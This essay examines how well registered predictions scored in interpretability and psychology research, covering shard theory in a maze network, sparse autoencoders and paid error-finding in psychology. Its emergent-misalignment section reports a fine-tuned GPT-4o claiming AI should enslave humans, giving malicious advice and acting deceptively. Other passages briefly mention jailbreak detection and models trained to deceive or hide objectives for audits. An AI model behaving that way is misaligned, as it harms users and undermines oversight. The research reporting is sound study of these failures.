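The retargeting question looks like a good one because the commenters disagreed and the answer seems to be a matter of fact. We can score each commenter against a forecaster who gave every threshold a 50 percent chance. A commenter who gave probability p to what happened gains log₂(p/0.5) bits, and a negative number is a loss.

| Share of activations edited | Commenter | Bits if it works | Bits if it doesn't |
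| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most 0.01% | Sceptic | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| At most 0.01% | Optimist | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| At most 0.1% | Sceptic | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| At most 0.1% | Optimist | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| At most 10% | Sceptic | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| At most 10% | Optimist | +0.8 | −2.3 |

(The thresholds overlap, so the rows can't be added together.)

One activation out of 32,768 is 0.003 percent, well under the lowest threshold. If reaching a range of destinations in the upper right counts as success, retargeting worked, and the optimist beats the sceptic by 1.6 bits at the 0.1 percent threshold. But the example in the question was the square x=4, y=7, which suggests that success requires being able to choose destinations all over the maze. A reader whose own prediction was about the far corners asked how often retargeting reached them. Turner estimated off the cuff that it reached the top left 50 percent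 of the time and the bottom right 14 percent of the time, with about 11 activations changed (0.03 percent of the layer). On those figures, the answer at the 0.1 percent threshold is no, and the sceptic wins by 1.0 bit.

Who was right therefore depends on the wording of the question. Turner hadn't done the calculations behind his estimates, and the March results contain no quantitative analysis of retargeting, so nobody could say whether it works in 75 percent of mazes. "Easily" is undefined, and it is unclear whether the mouse must reach the destination or only set off towards it, or whether the percentage refers to one layer or the whole network. The sceptic pointed out that how activations are counted could make the task much easier. The question was also whether the team "can" do this, so a failed attempt doesn't establish that the answer is no, as a better edit might exist.

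The reader who asked about the corners had written a much more precise prediction. They were 75 percent confident that the team would not find a way, by editing less than 10 percent of activations, to get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least a third of the time within a set number of steps. By Turner's estimates, the mouse meets that standard for one corner but not the other, so whether the prediction was right depends on how "or" is read.

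A version that could be clearly judged true or false might read, "In 100 random mazes, each with a randomly chosen destination, the mouse will reach the destination within 200 steps in at least 75 of them after the team changes no more than three activations in the middle layer." This takes about as long to write as the original prediction, and a reviewer of a registered report would probably have demanded something like it.

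### Questions that begin "We will conclude"

Two questions were about the team's future conclusions. Readers had to give the probability that "we will conclude" that the network contains at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the top-right corner. They also had to predict whether the team would conclude that retraining was more promising than editing for changing how often the mouse goes to the cheese.

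The optimist refused to give a number for either question and wrote "conclude what you want%". The sceptic gave the first question 65 percent but didn't understand what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant in the second. Another commenter gave the first question 60 percent, or 85 percent if "roughly" meant "very roughly".

These are predictions about people who already favoured shard theory. If the team had been inclined to see two shards in any mixed behaviour, a reader who knew this could have scored well without knowing anything about the network. The results post gives some reason to worry about this. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and for a while they "wrote off" mazes that fit neither as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer than they had assumed. To their credit, they reported the error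 themselves. The registered question probably could not have revealed it, because "at least two sub-policies" would count as correct both before and after they noticed it.

Self-judged questions are useful because some conceptual claims have no mechanical test, and the people who spent months on a network may be the best judges of what is in it. An outsider could still make the final judgment, or the team could state in advance what would make them conclude the opposite.

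The list also had questions that a computer could settle, including the linear-probe question and how often the mouse's most likely move is also the one that the network's estimate of future reward ranks highest. The March results included neither of these, though the team said both analyses were under way. Turner later explained that the team didn't have answers to every question and that he had included some questions so that readers couldn't guess the findings. This precaution is sensible when the results already exist, but it means a forecaster can't know which answers anyone will ever check.

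### Whether the predictions could separate the two views

We may learn little about shard theory even from a clear question. The probe question is an example, because a planner seeking the cheese and a cheese shard both have to represent where the cheese is. The two commenters disagreed about much else, but their answers to this question were within ten percentage points of each other.

Retargeting has the same problem. One reader asked why the team took channel 55 to be part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese rather than its belief about where the cheese is. If it is a belief, editing it would send even a mouse with a single objective to the wrong place. Turner answered that he counts changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is as retargeting its motivation, which clarifies his use of the word but doesn't show which framing is right. Grietzer gave a better answer, that different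 cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions, which is closer to shard theory. But the team didn't yet understand how the rest of the network uses those channels.

The question about a "single mesa objective" was the direct test, and the team inferred from the results that the network has no such objective. Of the five commenters who gave a probability that it would have one, four said 10 percent or less and one said 80 percent. If the team is right, the result separates the sceptic from the optimist by only 0.14 bits, but from the commenter who said 80 percent by about 2.2 bits. Turner wrote that the finding refutes very confident versions of the view that training selects for goals that maximise reward. Another reader asked in reply whether anyone believes that.

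Turner's prediction about distance best separated the views. A simple planner that prefers its rewards soon should care only about how many steps away the cheese is. Turner predicted from shard theory that straight-line distance would also matter, even between mazes with the same number of steps, because in training the mouse had mostly moved towards cheese that looked close. Testing this was the only experiment on the mouse's behaviour that he proposed before the project began. The March post listed the effect among its main findings.

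The April analysis found only weak evidence that straight-line distance influences the network. Leaving it out of the model reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in one batch of 10,000 runs and not at all in a second. Turner said afterwards that he would not have made it a headline result. The sceptic had predicted that straight-line distance would matter and steps would not. The data contradict the prediction about steps, but the sceptic's reasoning shows that someone could expect a straight-line effect without starting from shard theory.

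The strongest influence, how close the cheese is to the top right, fits shard theory well because the mouse earned all its rewards there. Several readers predicted this influence from the simpler idea that the mouse had learned to go up and to the right, and one gave it a 90 percent probability. Grietzer and Turner also described a single set of preferences that might produce the same pattern. The mouse would value being near the top right on every turn, get a fixed bonus for the cheese, prefer earlier rewards, and not know that eating the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would fit the data in detail but hadn't tested it.

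One commenter on the question list anticipated the difficulty and asked whether the team had also written down what they expected if their assumptions held and if they failed. Without that, the commenter said, a researcher can explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. Szollosi and colleagues raised the same concern about loose theories in psychology, and listing probabilities doesn't resolve it.

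### Was the network too weak to tell?

Some critics thought the network couldn't settle the question, however the team phrased it. One argued that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents and predicted that, as agents improve, "it wants the cheese" will describe them better than a collection of shards. Another thought the simplicity of the training task was a bigger problem than the size of the network.

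Turner replied that the network was more than strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer could also learn to do so. Ulisse Mini, another member of the team, had retrained networks of the same design and seen similar behaviour. Turner added that he had not found the mouse weak when he watched the videos before any experiments, and he doubted that others would have called it weak in advance.

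This is a good reply to the claim that the network couldn't solve mazes, but the critic's main concern was whether the mixed behaviour would survive better training. Turner said that even a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15x15 squares sometimes went to the corner. The critic predicted that such a mouse would get the cheese more than 95 percent of the time. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and pointed to data in the original study. So the corner-seeking persisted but became rare once the training covered most of the maze.

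They also discussed a test on DreamerV3, a more sophisticated learning algorithm. The critic offered an even-odds bet that, with the same training mazes, it would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes. Turner said that would somewhat surprise him. The bet would have given them a numerical prediction that distinguished between their views, but the discussion ended without an agreed bet or a result.

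### The review that Turner promised

TurnTrout wrote in the original post that the team would publish its own answers in a retrospective, and the results post repeated the promise. As of December 2025, none of the posts that link back to the question list is that retrospective, so it probably never appeared.

Turner believed that shard theory had helped him reach the truth faster, and that he wouldn't have tried these experiments without it. But he added that judging how much credit the theory deserves would depend on his preregistered predictions and reasoning. Without them, readers would have only his impression that the theory was useful, which is the kind of impression that registration is supposed to check.

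Turner published a few of his credences, all about the editing technique. Early in the project, he gave 60 percent to the claim that adding and subtracting activations could "quickly ablate or modify" the values of a language model without retraining. He lowered this to 35 percent on 4 March 2023 and raised it to 65 percent five days later, after seeing more results. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that its researchers had steered to fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner called himself "extremely prescient" and recalled having given 60 percent to the technique being "a big deal" for language models.

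The original claim was narrower than that. He had written that whether the technique would work "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question. A correct 60 percent forecast scores 0.26 bits better than a coin toss. He may deserve more credit, since he made the forecast before he knew of anyone steering a language model this way. He would gain 2.6 bits against someone who had said 10 percent, but nobody had put such a forecast on record. Because he registered the prediction, anyone can compare his later memory of it with what he wrote.

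Steering networks by adding activations has been more successful than shard theory, the framing behind the maze study. Within a year of the study, researchers had used the technique to steer the language models GPT-2-XL and Llama-2. Shard theory has had no comparable success, but no decisive failure either. A post of 1 April 2023 announcing its "definitive confirmation" was an April Fools' joke. In *d0themath's shortform*, the forum user d0themath remembers the theory as one of many frameworks that competed to explain AI systems just after ChatGPT became popular. That recollection is weak evidence about the theory's standing in 2026, but it is consistent with people gradually ceasing to discuss the theory rather than an experiment refuting it.

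### A registered prediction that clearly failed

Other interpretability researchers have since registered predictions under stricter rules. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner describes an experiment for the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses a method that splits a network's weights into many small pieces. To make sense of the pieces, researchers have to group those that work together as one mechanism. They usually group pieces that matter on the same inputs (coactivation). Mayner predicted that Fisher cosine, a measure that compares how pieces affect the network's output, would work better.

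He tested both on 20 small networks whose correct grouping was known, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Coactivation scored 0.99, while Fisher cosine scored −0.01, no better than a control with shuffled data.

Mayner had also set a rule in advance for interpreting the results. To show that it was working, coactivation had to score at least 0.60 on a separate test of whether it could tell related pieces from unrelated ones. If it passed and matched the correct grouping while Fisher cosine didn't, the hypothesis was refuted. On 27 artificial examples, Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and coactivation scored about zero. Mayner didn't count this favorable result as a win over a working method, because coactivation had scored only 0.47 on the qualifying test. The maze team had no similar rule for deciding when a result counted against shard theory.

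The study has clear limits. Goodfire published it on its own site, the networks are small, and Mayner registered a direction rather than a probability, so his failed prediction can't be scored in bits. His question was also much narrower than whether agents are made of shards, which made it easier to answer cleanly. He had planned to finish with a 67-million-parameter language model, making sure that no document had text in both the training and test data, but the data no longer showed which document each passage came from. He reported no verdict on the original question and wrote an amended plan before computing any test results. Coactivation also did better in the amended comparison.

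## Outsiders' forecasts about sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment

Turner and Mayner predicted the results of their own experiments. Someone outside a project has less at stake in the results and can't steer the experiments towards their prediction. Outsiders have made forecasts about sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret what happens inside a language model, and about emergent misalignment, a side effect of training.

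### Why readable features felt like understanding

A language model's activations are hard to read because a single one often plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites them in a more readable form. It turns the activations at one point in the model into a long list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given text. It then rebuilds the activations from that list. A common version learns by minimising

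‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features that are not zero)

where x stands for the activations, x̂ for the rebuilt copy, and λ for how heavily the training penalises each active feature. The hope is that each feature will stand for one concept. Two teams invented the method in 2023, one at Conjecture and one at Anthropic, according to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by turning up one such feature.

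Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. If they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the label comes to mind at once, like the answer to an easy word puzzle, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to check it against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a feature's weaker activations often don't seem to fit any clear label. They also describe how an average readability score can mislead. If most features in a sparse autoencoder each responded to one particular pair of words, and a few unreadable features captured everything else, nearly every feature would be easy to label, but the labels would explain very little about the model.

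### Casper's ten predictions

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, had long argued that the field should show its tools are useful for practical tasks. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The paper came out later that month, and Casper scored his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). Their full wording survives in a Manifold prediction market question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

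| The paper would include | Probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People judging whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down while the model runs | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
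| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE better than standard cheap methods do | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | No |
| Using an SAE to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, rather than ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

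Every outcome Casper thought likely happened, and none of the others he forecast did. Under the scoring used for the maze predictions, he did 8.0 bits better than someone who gave every item 50 percent. He judged the outcomes himself, but his original wording makes his rulings easier to check. For instance, he ruled that Anthropic's work on safety-relevant features did not count as fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not compared it with other methods. He had written beforehand that a fix would need to compete with screening the training data to be useful.

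Casper also scored the paper. It earned 1 − p points for each item it did and lost p points for each item it didn't do, where p was the probability he had given that item. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper "underperformed" his expectations. He had expected 3.74 of the ten items and got three. But if we treat the items as independent, his probabilities imply that this was the most likely set of results, with a 33 percent chance that none of the seven unlikely items would happen.

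The score therefore can't support his criticisms of the paper, but some of them are sound anyway. He objected that Anthropic showed hand-picked examples and didn't test whether SAEs beat simpler methods. He also began to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did. Commenters thought parts of this were too harsh. One replied that it matters whether the technique works on larger models at all, and that independent researchers can't run that experiment.

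The forecast had a deeper weakness. It concerned what Anthropic would choose to publish, so an item could fail because SAEs can't do it or because nobody at Anthropic tried. When Casper made eight more predictions later that year, again about the next big papers, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that the outcome would depend on how a team divides its results into papers. He recommended predicting what would happen by a given date. The Manifold question did set a date, asking whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items within a year on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025, but we can't tell from that whether anyone managed one or two of the harder items.

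Nobody at Anthropic had published rival probabilities, either. An SAE enthusiast might have given much the same numbers for a single paper, and then Casper's success would be little evidence of who understood the method better. Casper was also optimistic on at least one question. A forecasting site gave a 63 percent chance that SAEs or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and he thought that was too low.

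### The harmful-intent test

Google DeepMind's team ran the kind of comparison Casper had asked for and published the results in March 2025. The detectors had to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, including when the prompt contained a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards). The team trained them on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some of the examples only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

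The baseline was a linear probe, the kind of simple formula mentioned in Turner's question list, fitted to all the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE version could use only one or a few features. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do worse than the baseline on familiar data but perhaps better on unfamiliar data, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on patterns peculiar to the training set.

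The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

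The SAEs also lost information. When the team fitted a linear probe to the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, and removing them probably made the linear probe look better than it otherwise would have. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could also find such flaws with simple methods.

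Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple baselines matched SAEs on several other uses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, describe a pattern in which promising SAE results "initially tricked" them but the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote the Kantamneni study, so the two sets of negative results are less independent than they look.

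DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority and turned to other topics, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool and did not claim that they are useless. Nanda said the team made this decision because several applications had failed, the features had known defects, and the successes were contrived. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

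### What the defenders said

Sam Marks, who had worked with SAEs in an auditing experiment, argued that even a perfect SAE might lose in the harmful-intent test. In his view, the test measured whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few human-understandable concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would. The DeepMind team partly agreed, writing in the same post as the results that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win.

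An agreement beforehand is supposed to prevent this dispute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic had given the SAE detector a 90 percent chance of losing and a defender had given it 70 percent. Its loss would provide only log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits, of evidence against the defender's view. Five independent failures of the same kind would provide 1.8 bits, which fits Nanda's account that the total changed his mind, rather than one experiment. But neither side had written down such numbers, so we don't know how much the defenders should have changed their minds.

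One reader proposed comparing how well a linear probe and an SAE predict what a model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. This test might separate the views better because a model may have its own concept that resembles "harmful intent" without matching the human one. A probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while an SAE might find the model's.

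Nanda still saw SAEs as useful for generating hypotheses. Marks put more weight on using them to remove a known but unwanted concept when researchers have no labelled examples of it. He had demonstrated this use by stopping a classifier from relying on gender, but that evidence weakened when simply deleting gendered words also did well on the task. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), teams investigated a model without knowing what hidden objective its trainers had given it. The exercise was a showcase for interpretability, but Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had since proved a good alternative to SAEs there. He also conceded that people who had hoped SAEs would list a model's concepts completely and accurately "probably do have a big update to make".

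Later evidence mostly supports that concession. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen, so the true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71 percent of the variance. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. Artificial data may be unlike a real model's activations, but the result is still a serious problem for anyone who takes good reconstruction as proof that an SAE has found the right features.

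Researchers still use the method. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (Nicholas, not Alex) at Anthropic, describes it as routine in 2026 to split activations into such features. The paper is about how to tell which features will change a model's behaviour, because a readable label isn't enough to tell.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

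Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers about its results, according to an announcement by Owain Evans, one of the authors, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In the announcement, Evans does not say how many researchers responded or how the team chose them.

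The survey guards against hindsight bias by recording people's expectations before they learn the outcome. The decoys help because asking only about the real finding would reveal that something happened.

It is unclear from Evans's description how good the decoys were. If most were dull, the real results would have seemed strange whatever people believed about language models. The respondents also rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can score their answers as forecasts. Nor does their surprise support any particular explanation. If their ratings amounted to a 5 percent chance, a framing that implied a 50 percent chance would have gained 3.3 bits over the common view, but the survey identified no such framing.

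A surprising result is also more likely than an expected one to be a mistake, so it needs more checking. The team had preregistered 48 extra questions to show that the effect did not depend on the eight it had used to develop the experiment. The effect persisted but was weaker, at around 3 percent of answers or less for every model in the original comparison except GPT-4o. A follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the case much stronger. It used three new datasets to produce small models that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, up from 6 percent, and coherent answers 99 percent of the time, up from 69 percent. It also found the effect in three families of models.

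### A referee who was no longer surprised

The paper later appeared in *Nature*, and the journal's *Peer Review File* shows why a record of expectations is useful. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". Another described the finding as original and "an unexpected generalisation effect" in a first report, but argued in a second that it "isn't surprising". The referee's reason was that earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly switch off refusal everywhere.

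This may be hindsight bias or just further thought. The referee had already mentioned the work on refusal in the first report, but without claiming that it predicted the result. The survey can't show what this referee would have said beforehand, but it weakens the claim that the result was obvious to everyone.

An experiment gave a better answer. If loss of refusal explained the effect, a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests should show it too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version, report that such models comply with harmful requests but don't become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code usually still refuse such requests. So the referee's explanation predicts the wrong pattern, whether or not anyone thought of it in advance.

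SAEs helped in the search for a better explanation. The reply to the referees cites work by Wang and colleagues, who used SAEs to find features that strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. They gave the strongest features names such as "toxic persona" and "sarcastic advice". Turning these features up or down changed the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than the labels alone. This use of SAEs fits Nanda's view that they are good for generating hypotheses.

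By mid-2026, researchers could predict part of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before the harmful fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. These predictions concern which questions bring out a known effect. The survey respondents had the harder task of judging whether there would be an effect at all.

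### How well experts predict results

In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt argue that researchers should collect forecasts routinely. A record of what experts expected lets readers see how much a result adds to existing beliefs. It can also make a null result worth publishing if most experts had expected a large effect. Researchers who can test only a few of their ideas can use forecasts to choose among them.

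Experts as a group can be quite good at forecasting experimental results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a button-pressing task under 15 incentives and psychological nudges. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and number of citations did not predict who was accurate. These findings are a reason to prefer a survey to one confident critic, although the forecasters knew the task well and had results from similar treatments to guide them.

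Predictions about AI research look harder. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues asked which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, using ideas and results from conference papers. On questions about language processing, human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task was right 64.4 percent of the time. On the full set of questions, the trained model was right 77 percent of the time. Models without the special training did no better than chance, so general knowledge of the field was not enough for people or models. All these forecasters chose between outcomes that someone else had listed, but to anticipate emergent misalignment, a forecaster would first have had to think of it.

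## Paid critics and assigned devil's advocates

A forecast can show that an idea is wrong, but it rarely shows which step is faulty. Someone has to check the work for mistakes, and few researchers want to do this for free. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page, both the critic and the researcher under scrutiny have little to gain and much to lose. Some psychologists have therefore tried paying critics, and organisations sometimes assign a colleague to argue against a plan.

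### A bounty on an unpublished study

In 2020, before submitting a finished paper to a journal, the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors let hired critics search it for errors in a trial called the Red Team Challenge. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) reports that twenty-two people answered a public call and the organisers randomly chose five, one for each of five kinds of expertise: the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, computational reproducibility (whether someone else can run the code and get the same numbers), and a "wildcard" for any other skill.

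Each critic received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors. The organisers told them to check every part of the project and gave them full access to the materials, data and code, which most journal reviewers don't have. The organisers also gave money to charity for each error: $100 for a major one that might invalidate the study's inferences, $20 for a minor reproducibility problem, and $10 for a minor problem that was easy to fix. They didn't offer authorship, because a critic who was also an author would lose a publication if the criticism made the paper unpublishable.

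Ruben Arslan, a psychologist who had already offered to pay people for finding errors in his own papers, decided which reports counted. Coles chose him partly because he had been sceptical of Coles's research plans at a conference.

The critics sent in 107 reports. Arslan found 18 separate critical issues in them, five of which were major. Two of the major issues were limitations the authors hadn't known about in a key manipulation (something the experimenters do to participants to produce an effect). The other three were a poorly designed and described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample.

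Coles and his co-authors delayed submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems. This is good evidence that they accepted the criticism, since running another study is much more work than rewording a paragraph. The organisers thought the original study would have been substantially better if someone had pointed out the problems before the team ran it. They thought a red team should ideally join at the start and criticise each step.

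The fees and donations came to $1,660, or about $330 per major error, not counting Arslan's and the authors' time. That seems cheap compared with the cost of building further research on a flawed study, but Lakens and Tiokhin concluded only that hiring a red team "can be done". Nobody sent the same manuscript to ordinary reviewers for comparison, and the authors had volunteered for the criticism.

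It is also unclear how much the money mattered. The critics had access and instructions that ordinary reviewers lack, and they said in interviews that the donations weren't a strong motive. They were happy to find problems for decent pay. Mind Matters quotes a report by Holly Else in *Nature* on two small trials in which journals paid reviewers about $250. The payments sped up the reviews without affecting their quality. Paying reviewers may therefore help get reviews done more than it helps reviewers notice problems.

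### Critics who have to find something

The wildcard reviewer was Tiago Lubiana, a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper for a journal and knew little about psychology. He writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (Lubiana, 2020) that he expected to catch a few statistical mistakes but found the manuscript excellent, as far as an outsider could tell, and the code better than most he had seen in biology. "But I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something," he writes. He suggested clearer variable names, packaging the code with the software it needs, and turning repeated passages into functions.

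He sent 11 reports, and Arslan judged one of them major. The median for the five critics was also 11, so two of them together must have sent at least 74 of the 107 reports. The total therefore reflects how readily two people filed reports more than how bad the manuscript was.

An objection from a critic who feels obliged to object is weak evidence that an idea is flawed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a critic objects to 95 percent of flawed ideas and 90 percent of sound ones. Each objection then provides log₂(0.95/0.90), or 0.08 bits, of evidence that the idea is flawed. If another critic speaks up only when something seems wrong, and objects to 70 percent of flawed ideas and 20 percent of sound ones, each objection provides 1.8 bits. When the obliged critic doesn't object, that provides log₂(0.10/0.05), or one bit, of evidence that the idea is sound, but this seldom happens.

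This counts only the fact that someone objected. A specific objection can be worth far more once someone has checked it, so the Red Team Challenge depended on Arslan's judgments. Without an arbiter, the authors could have dismissed the major issues along with the suggestions about variable names.

Being hired had advantages for Lubiana. He had a clear task, and he believed a poor review wouldn't damage his career. He also didn't have to say whether the work was new or important, as journal reviewers usually do, and he couldn't have judged that.

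### Paying for errors in published papers

ERROR, which stands for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research, applies the same approach to influential psychology papers that are already published. Malte Elson, Ian Hussey and Arslan lead the project, which began in February 2024. The University of Bern gave it 250,000 Swiss francs for four years, and the team plans to have about 100 papers checked in that time.

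Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) reports that a reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors, to a maximum of 2,500 francs. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* puts the minimum payment for a reviewer who finds no errors at $285.

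The reviewer earns more if an error is serious and the authors earn more if it isn't, so ERROR's staff decide how serious it is. The budget averages 2,500 francs per paper. A review that finds nothing serious costs up to 1,500 francs in fees, while one that leads to the maximum bonus could cost 3,750. The project can afford to review its 100 papers only if very serious errors are fairly rare.

A commenter on a statistics blog suggested that researchers might plant errors in a paper and split the bounty with a friend. The project's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer. The paper would also have to become influential years before anyone could collect a few thousand francs.

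### An error in a core conclusion

One review found an error that undermined a main claim in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues. They had reported that white residents' implicit racial prejudice was associated with disproportionate police killings of Black people in the same region, even after accounting for demographic differences. They measured prejudice with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures.

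According to the *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the problem was that the study measured "disproportionate" as a difference between two proportions, which did not properly adjust for the size of the Black population.

Suppose that in two regions, police kill Black residents at twice the rate of other residents. In the first region, 5 percent of residents are Black, so Black people make up 9.5 percent of those killed, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. In the second, 30 percent are Black, and they make up 46 percent of those killed, a difference of 16 points. The extra risk to a Black resident is the same in both regions, but the measure is more than three times as high in the second. Anything that varies with the Black share of the population, possibly including white residents' test scores, could then appear to predict police violence.

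A model that better adjusted for population showed no significant relationship between prejudice scores and killings. A separate result did hold up: killings were related to how strongly white residents associated Black people with weapons. ERROR recommended that the authors ask the journal for a correction.

The other reviews found less serious problems. The *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* covers a study of people's moods during the Covid-19 pandemic. Lades et al. had written that they corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, but they had done so only in the supplement. With the correction, 11 of the 42 significant results in the article were no longer significant. They had also treated repeated answers from the same person as independent, and fixing this changed the significance of one more result. The main conclusions still held, but ERROR recommended correcting the article.

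In the *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer had to repair old code before it would run, then reproduced the main results apart from small discrepancies in reporting and rounding. The *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, on a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, also lists only minor errors.

### Checking one paper thoroughly

ERROR's first review shows how hard it is to remove every error, even when everyone cooperates. The review covered a paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist, on tasks in which people must respond to one signal and hold back at another. Wessel found that about 40 percent of the earlier studies he surveyed used a version of the task that didn't properly measure holding back.

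Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, checked a tenth of the papers in that survey, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. He found miscopied values, papers that Wessel had missed and a coding mistake in a figure, none of which changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every paper, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. He calculated a 52 percent chance that he and a trainee had made the same mistake without either catching it. Nature reports that a simulation he wrote gave a 96 percent chance that at least one error remained in the data.

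Wessel told the journal's editor, who decided that the errors didn't need a correction. But his laboratory discussed the programme at length, and he said it had shown many of his colleagues the value of having someone else check their code. That lesson may do more good than correcting the paper.

### Few authors agree, and reviewers are scarce

By August 2024, ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review for only 17. Many never answered the emails. Others had lost the data or said they couldn't legally share it. The project needs the authors' consent because in most cases only they can supply the data and code. Elson (2025) acknowledges in *The ERROR project* that many highly cited papers will therefore go unchecked.

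Authors who agree to a review are unlikely to be typical. Wessel had gone to college with Elson, admired his work and discussed with him which paper to submit. Wessel chose one he had written alone, partly so that no former student without a permanent job would suffer if Poldrack found something serious. Researchers who doubt their own results have less reason to take part, so the papers ERROR reviews may have fewer errors than the average influential paper.

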